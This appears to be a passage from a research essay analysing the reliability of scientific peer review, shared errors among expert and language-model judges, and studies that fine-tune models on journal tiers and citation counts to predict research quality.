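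Some disagreement also comes from reasonable differences in how reviewers weigh a submission's qualities. To identify these differences, a study would have to ask reviewers what they are trying to reward, or have them score each quality separately. Such differences can't be the whole explanation, because Erosheva and colleagues cite earlier work in which reviewers agreed no more on originality or methodology than on overall merit. Expertise doesn't remove disagreement either. In the Norwegian data, reviewers whom the funders chose for their knowledge of the topic disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers.

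Another cause is that reviewers notice different things. After NeurIPS 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and their supervisors the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had reached different decisions. In some cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. But in 48% of responses, the chairs and supervisors called the paper borderline and said there was no real disagreement. They stood by their own committee in 45% of responses and sided with the other in 7%.

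Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used a language model to break the 2021 reviews into individual claims. They estimate that one reviewer raises only about 6% of the distinct issues that further reviewers would eventually raise. Just 34% of reviewers' claims also appeared in the other committee's reviews. Some criticisms were plainly wrong. Of those that a reader could check against the paper, the paper refuted 18%, according to the language model. (It checked the final versions, so in some cases the authors may have fixed the problem after the review.)

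A single low score can be noise, or it can mean that one reviewer found a flaw the others missed. If one reviewer in four finds that a proof is wrong, the right response is to reject the paper rather than average the four scores. A model trained on scores will treat that reviewer as an outlier unless it can recognize the flaw from the text.

### Agreement and correctness

Reviews can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept papers based on the number of references. The committees would always agree, but their decisions would have little to do with quality. Reviewers who all distrust novel work would agree too. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models are more consistent than human committees, but for the same reason, this is little evidence that they are more accurate.

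Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how many citations the 2014 submissions had received. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the average review score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

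Reviewers also answered a separate question about whether a paper might have a major impact. Among accepted papers, their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that confidence reflects how clearly a paper is written, which may also help it attract citations.

There are reasons to be cautious about the near-zero correlation. Accepted papers cover a narrow range of scores, which weakens any correlation. The committees may also have accepted some low-scoring papers for strengths that the scores missed, and those papers would then be cited more than their scores suggest. Citations are also an imperfect measure of a paper's quality.

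Noise in the scores could also contribute, but not by much. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the scores' reliability gives an estimate of what it would be without noise. Even if the average scores' reliability within each group were as low as 0.25, removing the noise would only double the correlations, to about 0.10 for accepted papers and 0.44 for rejected ones. By these figures, a model that perfectly captured the reviewers' consensus would help filter out weak papers but would be nearly useless for predicting which accepted papers would be highly cited.

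### How much an imitator could gain

Suppose that one review has a reliability of 0.3, the consensus has a correlation of 0.5 with the true worth of the research, and individual departures from the consensus contain no useful information. A single reviewer's scores then have a correlation with true worth of 0.5 × √0.3, or 0.27. The correlation is 0.38 for a panel of three and 0.50 for a model that imitates the consensus perfectly. The model would be 1.8 times as valid as a typical reviewer and 1.3 times as valid as the panel, and these ratios would be the same whatever the quality of the consensus. The model's advantage would be smaller if some reviewers departed from the consensus because they had noticed something it missed.

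A model trained on thousands of reviewers has far more room to improve on them than Goldberg's equations had with clinicians, because it can remove personal differences between reviewers as well as occasion noise. Duplicate reviews can't separate the two, but that doesn't matter for such a model.

Real models will not reproduce the consensus perfectly, but researchers can estimate how close they come by comparing their scores with those of reviewers they never learned from. At a reliability of 0.3, one reviewer's scores correlate at 0.30 with another's, and the average of three reviewers' scores correlates at 0.41 with a fourth's. A model whose scores correlate above 0.30 with a new reviewer's is closer to the consensus than a typical reviewer is, and one above 0.41 is closer than the average of three reviewers. This test requires no data on how the research turned out, so it can't show whether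 the consensus is right.

The value of improving on reviewers' judgments varies with the quality of the submissions. Reviewers agree much more about whether a submission is weak or strong than about how submissions within either group compare. When Erosheva and colleagues looked only at the better 69% of NIH applications, or only at the worst 45%, their main estimate of reliability fell to zero. Part of that drop is artificial, because they chose the groups using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. Pier's 25 applications avoid this problem because an earlier round of review had selected them, and agreement on them was also close to zero.

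The NeurIPS committees also disagreed about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee recommended 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or other special attention and the other recommended 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. When one committee highlighted a paper, the other rejected it 48% of the time, almost as often as it rejected papers the first had accepted without highlighting (51%). Committees chose the highlights partly for their broad appeal, so the comparison doesn't test judgments of quality alone, but it gives little sign that reviewers recognize exceptional work more reliably than good work.

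Even slight agreement among reviewers would give a model something to learn. If a single review of a strong proposal had a reliability of 0.05, it would take the average of 57 reviews to reach 0.75. No funder could recruit that many reviewers for every proposal, but a model trained on a large number of reviews might approximate their average. If the reliability is zero, there is no consensus to recover, however much data the model has.

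## Errors that scientists share

Averaging can't remove errors that experts share, so how much a crowd can improve on one expert depends on the correlation between the experts' errors, ρ. This correlation is 0 when one expert's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 when all the experts make the same error every time.

If *n* experts each have an error variance of σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then the sum of the errors has a variance made up of *n* variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives

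variance of the average error = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation between experts' errors, ρ, is 0.3, averaging ten experts' judgments cuts the error variance to 0.3 + 0.7/10, or 0.37, of one expert's. Adding more experts shrinks only the second term, so the variance can't fall below 0.30 of one expert's.

Dividing σ² by this variance gives n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), the number of independent experts whose average would be equally accurate. When ρ is 0.3, averaging ten experts is as accurate as averaging 2.7 independent ones, and adding more experts can't raise that number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

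| Experts averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Most independent experts a crowd can be worth | no limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

A model that perfectly learned the consensus of thousands of reviewers would match the "unlimited" row. At a ρ of 0.3, its error variance would be 70% lower than a single reviewer's, but only about a fifth lower than that of ten reviewers' combined vote.

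The duplicate reviews at conferences and funders aren't enough to determine ρ, the correlation between two reviewers' errors, because reviewers can agree by both being right or by sharing an error. In the earlier example, one review had a reliability of 0.3, and the consensus had a correlation of 0.5 with true worth. Of every 100 units of variation in one reviewer's scores, 30 are common to all reviewers. A quarter of those (0.5 squared), or 7.5 units, reflect true worth, and the other 22.5 are shared error. The remaining 70 units are the reviewer's own error, so ρ is 22.5/92.5, or 0.24. With the same reliability, ρ would be 0 if the consensus were always right and 0.3 if it were unrelated to true worth.

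### Where the correlation comes from

Scientists in the same field learn from the same textbooks, courses, conferences and papers. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) use Thomas Kuhn's term "paradigm" for the resulting consensus on which questions are worth asking, which methods suit them and even what an answer might look like. They also draw on research in which experts' judgment got sharply worse outside the area where they had learned it, and was sometimes worse than a simple formula. Reviewers who extrapolate from the same training will probably err in the same direction.

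The literature that scientists share also has gaps. If 20 laboratories test a treatment that doesn't work, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, on average one of them gets a positive result by luck. If only that laboratory publishes, every reviewer reads the same misleading paper, so asking more reviewers doesn't correct the error.

Bao and colleagues searched the abstracts of medical and social science papers from 2010 to 2025 for null claims, which are statements that there was no effect, relationship or difference. About three-quarters of the abstracts had none. Many studies have no null result to report, so this figure doesn't show how many results were suppressed. In their simulation of a field that suppresses nulls, the average published effect was too large and the literature looked more precise than it was. Small effects were distorted the most. Running more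 studies reduced the error from individual studies but not the bias they shared.

Language models learn from the same published record as scientists. Bao and colleagues had 26 models propose hypotheses, and every one proposed null hypotheses less often than scientists did, including the two systems that could search the web.

Prestige and incentives can also shift a whole field's judgments in the same direction. If reviewers know a proposal comes from a famous laboratory, they may all raise their scores. Bao and colleagues found that biologists and medical researchers gave more weight than social scientists to whether an idea was likely to be true. They suggest that expensive failed experiments make biology and medicine cautious. This caution is an error only if those fields would gain more from riskier work, and ratings can't show whether they would.

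### Novel proposals and papers

Boudreau and colleagues tested how reviewers treat novelty by running a grant competition at a US medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals on endocrine disease to each of 142 researchers, who scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote it. A proposal counted as novel if many pairs of its subject keywords had never appeared together in any of the roughly 21 million articles then in the PubMed database.

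After adjustment for topic, format and the author's record, the most novel proposal had an estimated score 2.67 points lower than the least novel. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth, while among conventional proposals a little more novelty raised the score. Reviewers' scores were no more spread out for novel proposals than for others. If novelty had only made reviewers less certain, the spread should have widened and the average stayed the same. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that no amount of averaging can correct the penalty.

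The estimate is fragile. The adjustment needed data available only for authors at the host university, so it covers 689 of the 2,130 scores. Without any adjustment, the drop was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues also acknowledge that very novel proposals may really have worse prospects on average. They had no results to compare with the scores, so they could not tell whether the shared tendency was a mistake.

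A second tendency in the same data is better supported because it comes from the random assignment. Reviewers scored proposals about one point lower when the subject was closest to their own expertise than when it was furthest away. Specialists may see more faults. Whatever the reason, a model trained on specialists' scores would learn a harsher standard than one trained on outsiders' scores, and a model trained on a mixture could treat score differences caused by the choice of reviewers as differences in proposal quality.

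In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) tracked later citations, though of published papers rather than proposals. They searched 661,643 articles from 2001 for those that cited pairs of journals no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to pairs from distant fields. They called the top 1% in each subject highly novel. Over 15 years, those papers had 57% higher odds than papers with no new pairs of being among the 1% most cited in their subject, but also 15% higher odds of being among the 10% least cited.

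Odds that are 57% higher would raise a paper's 1% chance of reaching the top group to about 1.6%, so a reviewer who predicts that a particular novel paper won't be a major success will almost always be right. If reviewers share an error here, it is in how they weigh a rare large success against many ordinary outcomes.

Highly novel papers were also less likely than others to be top cited in their first two years, and became more likely only from the fourth. After 15 years, their odds of being top cited by other fields were 95% higher, but they had no significant advantage within their own field. They appeared in journals whose impact factor, a measure of average recent citations, was about 17% lower than that of the journals that published comparable papers.

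The Scientist's *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* describes an analysis of 450,000 articles from 1980, which found that very few were rarely cited for five years and then highly cited over the next 15. This is compatible with the average lag of a few years that Wang and colleagues describe across thousands of papers, since that lag can occur even if very few papers follow this pattern. Their measure also slightly favors novel papers, because a new pair of journals counted only if another paper reused it within three years.

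### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active. It compared the small research areas around these scientists' recent papers with similar areas whose leading scientists had survived.

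After a scientist died, the number of papers in the scientist's area fell by 20.7% among collaborators and rose by 8.6% among everyone else. The increase was larger for papers that were later cited more. Outsiders' papers in the top 1% by long-run citations rose by about 38%, while those in the least cited quarter didn't increase. The outsiders worked on the area's central topics but drew on other literature, and mostly didn't build on the dead scientist's work.

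Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the eminent scientists had used grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the leader. This is only indirect evidence about judgment, because it shows who entered a field, not what reviewers thought of them. But it suggests how a field's shared view can persist without anyone enforcing it. A model trained on the field's papers from before the leader's death would have had few contributions from outsiders to learn from.

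### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are a cleaner test of whether experts err together, because the results arrive within months and don't depend on anyone's opinion of the research. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

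In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Company leaders, the main exception to this underestimation, were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on employment and economic output by then.

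Todd's account of his mistake suggests why so many people made it. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old and new trends. Anyone who looked at the same chart and reasoned the same way would have been wrong in the same direction. An average of those forecasts would have been wrong too, and a model trained to imitate them would have learned to expect slow progress.

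Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports smaller errors. The median forecast of the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also close on most of the other benchmarks, but it was 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and about 13 too low for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. The forecasts Todd criticizes most looked further ahead, so errors from a wrong assumption about the trend had more time to grow.

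These misses are also correlated. Scores in mathematics, programming and computer use all rise when AI improves faster than expected, so a forecaster who misjudges the overall pace will miss on every benchmark. The record is good evidence that forecasters shared one large error, but weak evidence about how often experts share errors in general.

### Where pooling works

Other forecasting studies found errors that largely cancel. In a 2018 study by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, 208 academic experts predicted how 15 incentives and messages would affect online workers' effort on a typing task. The average forecast was more accurate than the forecasts of 96% of the individual experts. If the experts had all made nearly the same errors, the average would have been about as accurate as a typical expert's forecast. Senior or highly cited researchers did no better than the others, so a funder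 could not have used reputation to identify the few who beat the average.

DellaVigna and Pope showed the experts the results of three other versions of the task before they made their forecasts, which probably prevented some shared errors by giving everyone the right scale. Reviewers of a new proposal seldom have comparable results to look at.

Scientists can also predict which published findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the experiment. In several replication projects, researchers answered surveys and traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated. Michael Gordon and others pooled four of these projects in 2021, covering 103 findings. Market prices predicted the correct outcome for 73% of them. The prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, almost the same as the 0.56 for average survey answers.

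A shared error remained in at least one of the projects. In the psychology prediction market that Anna Dreber and others reported in 2015, the average final price implied that about 55% of findings would replicate, but only 39% of the 41 completed replications succeeded. Being equally overconfident about every finding would have little effect on a choice between two findings, but it would lead someone to trust too many findings overall.

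The evidence on grants is harder to interpret. In a 2015 paper, Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared review scores with later output for more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Even after adjusting for applicants' earlier records, they found that grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. In 2016, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalyzed the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20% and concluded that the scores distinguished poorly between productive and unproductive grants.

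Both results can hold, because a real average difference can be small compared with the variation among grants that have the same score. When only the top 10% or 20% of proposals get money, the reanalysis is closer to the funder's problem. Neither paper separates independent error from shared error. Scores could fail among the best proposals because small panels are noisy, which a model could fix, or because all reviewers overlook the same things, which a model imitating them would also overlook. Li and Agha's result does establish that the panels' common view has some connection with later output.

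This evidence may mean that experts' errors cancel best on questions that resemble ones they have seen answered. Psychologists have seen many findings fail to replicate, and economists know many experiments on incentives. Experts have less relevant experience with very novel proposals and abrupt changes in the rate of progress, so they fall back on shared assumptions. No study here compares the two kinds of question directly.

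### When the outcome measure shares the error

A later result can expose an error that scientists share only if it isn't affected by the same error. Citations, the most common measure, may not meet this condition, because the people who cite papers have the same training and read the same journals as the people who review them.

To illustrate the danger with a small calculation, suppose that true worth and the reviewers' shared error are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. Suppose also that citations equal true worth plus that shared error plus random variation, which also has a variance of 1.

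| Judge | Correlation with true worth | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitator of the consensus (worth plus shared error) | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Judge who knows true worth exactly | 1.00 | 0.58 |

When both are measured by citations, the imitator looks much better than a judge who is never wrong. A researcher who trained a model on reviews and tested it on citations would see a strong result and have no way to notice the error that reviewers and citing scientists share.

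Wang and colleagues' findings suggest that some citation counts reflect scientists' shared errors more than others. Novel papers do worst in counts from the first two or three years and in counts from their own field. Citations over 15 years from other fields come from people with different training, who may not share the original reviewers' blind spots. But these counts favor methods and tools that many fields can use over an important result that only specialists need.

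| Measure | How it could carry the judges' error |
|---|---|
| Journal rank or funding decision | Reviewers and editors from the same field produce it directly |
| Early citations, or citations from the same field | Colleagues with similar views decide what to cite |
| Long-run citations from other fields | Less directly, though prominent journals and authors still attract attention |
| Whether a finding replicates | Little in the result itself, but scientists choose which findings to repeat |
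| Measured performance, such as a benchmark score | Little in the score itself, but experts choose the benchmark |

Even the last two cover only work that somebody chose to do. Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem because the deaths they studied changed who entered a field for reasons unrelated to the merit of the newcomers' ideas.

### Adding a judge with different errors

If more experts can't remove a shared error, a model might, provided that its own errors are different. It doesn't have to be better than the experts. When two judges have error variances of σ₁² and σ₂², and their errors have a correlation of *c*, the best weighted average of the two has an error variance of

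σ₁²σ₂²(1 − c²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2cσ₁σ₂)

Combining the panel of ten (error variance 0.37) with a clearly worse model (0.60) gives an error variance of 0.23 if their errors are unrelated, which is lower than any number of such experts could reach. If the correlation between the panel's and the model's errors, *c*, is 0.5, the combined variance is 0.33, about what adding ten more experts would achieve. Once *c* reaches 0.79, adding the model no longer helps.

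A model trained only to imitate those experts learns the errors they share. A perfect imitator of their consensus has an error variance of 0.30, all of it shared error. The panel of ten has the same shared error plus some noise, so averaging the panel with the imitator is no better than using the imitator alone. A model can add something new only if it draws on other information, such as experimental results or knowledge from another field, and training on the experts' verdicts hasn't taught it to ignore that information.

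Researchers still have few measurements of how far models' errors about research differ from scientists' errors. Several recent studies measure how far errors differ from one model to another, which matters to anyone hoping to replace a panel of reviewers with a panel of models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models as judges and found an average error correlation of 0.39. By the formula above, the nine are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 5% or so of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

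*SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes.

| Study | Judges in the panel | Average error correlation | Independent judges they are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
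| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 0.2 (implied) | 3.5 |

These correlations are similar to or higher than those for human reviewers, which the reliability of research reviews implies are between 0 and 0.3. The comparison is rough, because the models did easier tasks with known answers and the human figure depends on how good the consensus is. Still, it gives no reason to expect a panel of models to be more varied than a panel of scientists.

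Mixing models from different developers reduces shared errors somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Mixing families therefore raises the limit for a large panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 2.9. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or random starting point of training didn't eliminate the shared errors.

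A panel with correlated errors can still be useful, as in *SynthAVE*, where the panel beat each of its members. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so voting often amplified the mistake.

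Two models can share errors by failing on the same questions or by giving the same wrong answer when they fail. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines both in one measure. It runs each model five times on every question, pairs the runs of two models, excludes the pairs in which both are right, and measures the share of the rest in which both give the same wrong answer. For someone combining judges, different wrong answers to a question are less harmful than identical ones, because the disagreement is at least a sign that something is wrong.

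More accurate models may not give more independent answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. Some of this agreement could come from the tests, since the questions that strong models still miss may be misleading or have a wrong answer key. But as models trained on the same material get better at learning from it, they may also end up with the same remaining misconceptions.

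## Models trained on publication and citation records

Two large public records show what scientists thought of each other's work: which journal published each paper, and how many later papers cited it. Gong and colleagues trained models on the journal records, and Tong and colleagues trained a model on the citation counts.

### From articles to pitches

Gong and colleagues began with published articles in eight social sciences. They used a language model to reduce each article to a pitch of 120 to 150 words and instructed it not to improve weak ideas. Each pitch gave the problem, the research question, the approach and the claimed contribution, but left out the results, the authors and the journal. One pitch was about whether listing gaming skills on a résumé hurts job applicants, compared with listing volleyball.

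The researchers labeled each pitch with its journal's prestige tier: exceptional, strong, fair or limited. In management, experts on the research team sorted 19 journals into the tiers. In the other fields, experts nominated journals for each tier, and the researchers checked the nominations against citation statistics and existing rankings. They then fine-tuned a separate set of models for each field to predict the tier from the pitch, and tested them on new pitches split equally among the tiers.

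| Field | Training examples | Best fine-tuned model | Best model without this training | GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on management only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 2,476 | 85.5% | 33.5% | 43.5% |
| Economics | 5,593 | 69.5% | 44.5% | 43.5% |
| Communication | 2,587 | 67.5% | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 2,094 | 65.5% | 31.9% | 35.0% |
| Management | 4,479 | 59.2% | 38.8% | (home field) 55.0% |
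| Political science | 2,931 | 58.5% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Business and finance | 4,550 | 55.5% | 33.5% | 39.0% |
| Public administration | 2,251 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 33.0% |

Chance is 25%. Fine-tuning raised accuracy in all 24 combinations of field and model that the researchers tested, by 35 percentage points on average.

### Editors and models in management

Only the management test included people: 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and 174 junior researchers, such as doctoral students and postdocs.

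| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eleven frontier models (average) | 31.1% |
| Individual junior researcher (average) | 31.7% |
| Individual editor (average) | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of about 21 juniors per pitch | 40.8% |
| Majority vote of about 3 editors per pitch | 41.6% |
| Four fine-tuned models (range) | 55.0–59.2% |

The frontier models, all from March 2026 or earlier, failed partly because they avoided giving low marks. Six of the eleven never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 rated 87% of the pitches "strong". GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested two months later, did no better.

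The editors' score of 41.6% leaves out 31 of the 120 pitches because the editors' votes on them were tied. This probably didn't put the editors at a disadvantage. If they had broken the ties and been right as often as an individual editor, their score would have been about 40%. On the other 89 pitches, the averaged predictions of two fine-tuned models were right 62.9% of the time.

A better objection is that the editors' panels were small, with an average of only 3.2 ratings per pitch. The juniors' vote was right 40.8% of the time with about 21 ratings per pitch, but only 36.1% with panels as small as the editors'. A similar gain from larger panels would bring the editors to about 46%, still well below the models.

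The fine-tuned models therefore beat both a typical editor and a panel at predicting journal tier. The study's data aren't enough to tell whether they beat the best editor. One editor was right about every pitch, but the 48 editors rated only eight pitches each on average, so at least one of them was likely to score unusually well by luck.

### A signal that no single editor holds

Gong and colleagues explain the result with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which exists in a community's practices even though no member can state it. Reviewers seldom agree on a paper, but over many years their decisions sort research into tiers. The models learn from that accumulated sorting rather than from any one person's opinion.

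Suppose, for example, that 10% of studies that repeat a known effect in a new occupation end up in a top journal and 50% in a bottom journal. An editor who handles a few of these studies a year may not notice the pattern, because chance decides so many individual cases. A model trained on hundreds of them can learn the pattern, and because it always predicts the most probable tier, its predictions don't reproduce the chance variation between cases.

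A journal tier may also be less noisy than a single decision. Authors choose where to submit, and when one journal rejects a paper they usually try another, so the final tier can reflect the opinions of several sets of reviewers and the authors' own view of their work.

Several checks fit this explanation. In every field, the models were more confident when they were right. The most confident tenth of their predictions were correct 94.6% of the time on average, although in management a tenth is only 12 pitches. Editors' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right. The fine-tuned models also agreed with each other far more than the editors did, but models trained on the same examples would agree even if they had all learned the same mistake.

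Gong and colleagues also trained a model on articles from 2015 to 2020. It classified 46.7% of the recent pitches correctly, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles. The old decisions were still informative, but the model predicted "exceptional" about 50% more often than it should have, which they attribute to rising standards at top journals.

When the researchers shortened the pitches to 40–60 words, the score of the largest fine-tuned model, GPT-4.1, fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, while that of the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The small model had apparently relied on details of wording or framing that the short pitches lacked, which its score on the full pitches did not show.

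In another experiment, models wrote out their reasoning before choosing a tier. They were trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a model repeat the kinds of answers that earn rewards, and received full credit for the right tier and 0.3 for a neighboring one. They scored 40.3%, lower than every model trained to name the tier directly. Gong and colleagues see this as a sign that the judgment is hard to put into words. But the experiment tested only one training setup, and Tong and colleagues got large improvements from models that reason in writing, so the explanation may not apply to research judgment in general.

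### Order, boundaries and topics

The models were trained and tested on the same kind of label, the journal's tier. They therefore resemble the equation fitted to the diagnoses in Goldberg's study rather than his models of clinicians. The survey asked editors to rate the quality of each idea, and a rating counted as correct only if it matched the journal's tier. Editors know their journals well, but they were not shown the 4,479 labeled pitches used to train the models.

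The editors agreed far more on the order of the pitches than on where one tier ends and the next begins. Their agreement on exact tiers was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.047. Krippendorff's alpha, which gives credit for near misses, was 0.307. Their votes also clustered in the middle tiers. Leading management journals accept only 4% to 10% of submissions, so an editor has good reason to call few ideas exceptional. On a test where a quarter of the pitches are exceptional, that habit lowers the editor's score even if the editor ranks the pitches well.

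Comparing two pitches doesn't require knowing where the boundaries between tiers lie. On 300 pairs, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 picked the pitch from the higher tier 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.0% before fine-tuning and 78.7% for GPT-5.2. This 8-point gain from fine-tuning is much smaller than the gain of about 30 points on the four-tier test, where models without fine-tuning scored near chance.

A rough calculation indicates how much of those 30 points could come from learning the boundaries. It assumes that the tiers are equally far apart, that a judge's impression of a pitch is its tier plus a normally distributed error, and that half of the pairs compared come from neighboring tiers, as half of the 300 did. A judge who gets 76.0% of these pairs right, ranks all 120 pitches and divides the ranking into four groups of 30 would put about 43% of the pitches in the correct tier. For a judge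 who gets 84.3% of the pairs right, the figure is about 53%, close to the fine-tuned model's 55.0%.

| GPT-4.1 | Pairs right | Correct tiers if it divided its own ranking evenly | Correct tiers on the actual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.0% | about 43% (estimate) | near 25% |
| After fine-tuning | 84.3% | about 53% (estimate) | 55.0% |

By this estimate, more than half of the improvement came from better cutoffs between tiers. Each tier held a quarter of the pitches, and the model ranked pitches well enough before any fine-tuning that dividing its ranking into four equal groups would have matched the editors' vote. The same adjustment might improve the editors' results, so a fairer comparison would average their ratings, rank the pitches by that average and divide the ranking in the same way.

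Better ordering accounts for the rest of the improvement, but it may not reflect better judgment of quality, because many journals specialize. In psychology, the "fair" tier includes the *Journal of Happiness Studies*, the "strong" tier includes the *Journal of Environmental Psychology*, and the "limited" tier includes *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality*. A model could place many pitches correctly from their subject alone. The pitches also reveal study designs, such as a three-wave survey, which may be more common in some journals than others.

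The differences between fields fit this suspicion. In economics, the best model was right 97% of the time when it predicted "fair", a tier that includes journals of economic history and health economics. It recognized only 46% of papers from the top five journals, which publish on all areas of economics, and often placed them in the tier below. Psychology's score of 85.5% is also implausibly high for a judgment of ideas alone. Gong and colleagues point out that execution, writing, editors' discretion and the choice of reviewers all affect where a paper appears. If so, even a perfect judge of ideas should often predict the wrong tier. They attribute the high score to psychology's more standardized publishing conventions, but specialized journals could also produce it.

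The researchers' main reply is that models without fine-tuning stay near chance, even though their training data probably covered journal prestige. The researchers argue that these models would do better if surface cues were enough. However, these models were prompted to rate a contribution, which is no reason to rate an idea lower because it concerns religion. When another version of the prompt named the journals in each tier, frontier models matched pitches to journals by topic and style, so the researchers excluded that version from their main comparison. Naming the journals didn't close the gap in management, so topic is unlikely to explain everything there.

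The training also transferred poorly to other fields. Models trained only on management averaged 32% to 38% in the other seven fields, compared with 65% for the best models trained on each field. GPT-4.1 transferred best, at 37.9%, but the best models with no such training averaged about 34%. If the models had mainly learned what makes a research question valuable, more of that learning should have carried over to neighboring social sciences. Testing them on journals absent from their training, or on pitches about the same topic from different tiers, would help separate the effect of quality from that of topic.

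On the 89 pitches without ties, the pair of fine-tuned models and the editors' vote were both wrong on 20, close to the 19 or so expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two judges who respond to the same merits usually find the same cases easy, so this result suggests that the models and the editors relied on different features. However, 89 pitches are too few to rule out a modest overlap beyond chance.

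Either the models or the editors were right on 77.5% of the pitches, but reaching that figure would require knowing which to believe on each pitch. Whether combining their judgments would improve decisions about research depends on whether the models add information about merit or about the subjects journals cover.

### A judge trained on citations

Tong and colleagues used pairs of papers instead of tiers. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers on the preprint server arXiv, matching papers from the same narrow field and about the same time. One paper in each pair had at least eight more citations than the other, and the lower count was at least 30% below the higher one. About 83% of the pairs were in physics.

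The model Scientific Judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. In training, it makes eight attempts at each pair, and each attempt receives a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely, which pushes the model toward the same majority answer that low-temperature sampling selects.

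The test pairs had wider citation gaps than the training pairs. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives results for the strongest version, built on the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from the same period as the training data | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
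| The same test, after training only on computer science | 1,000 | 69.7% | 76.4% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at the conference ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Some of the improvement came from the models answering more consistently. One of the smallest models scored only 5.3% before training, far below random guessing, which means it usually chose a paper for its position rather than its content. After training, it scored 61.9%. The larger models had less of this problem, but the published scores don't separate better judgment from more consistent answers.

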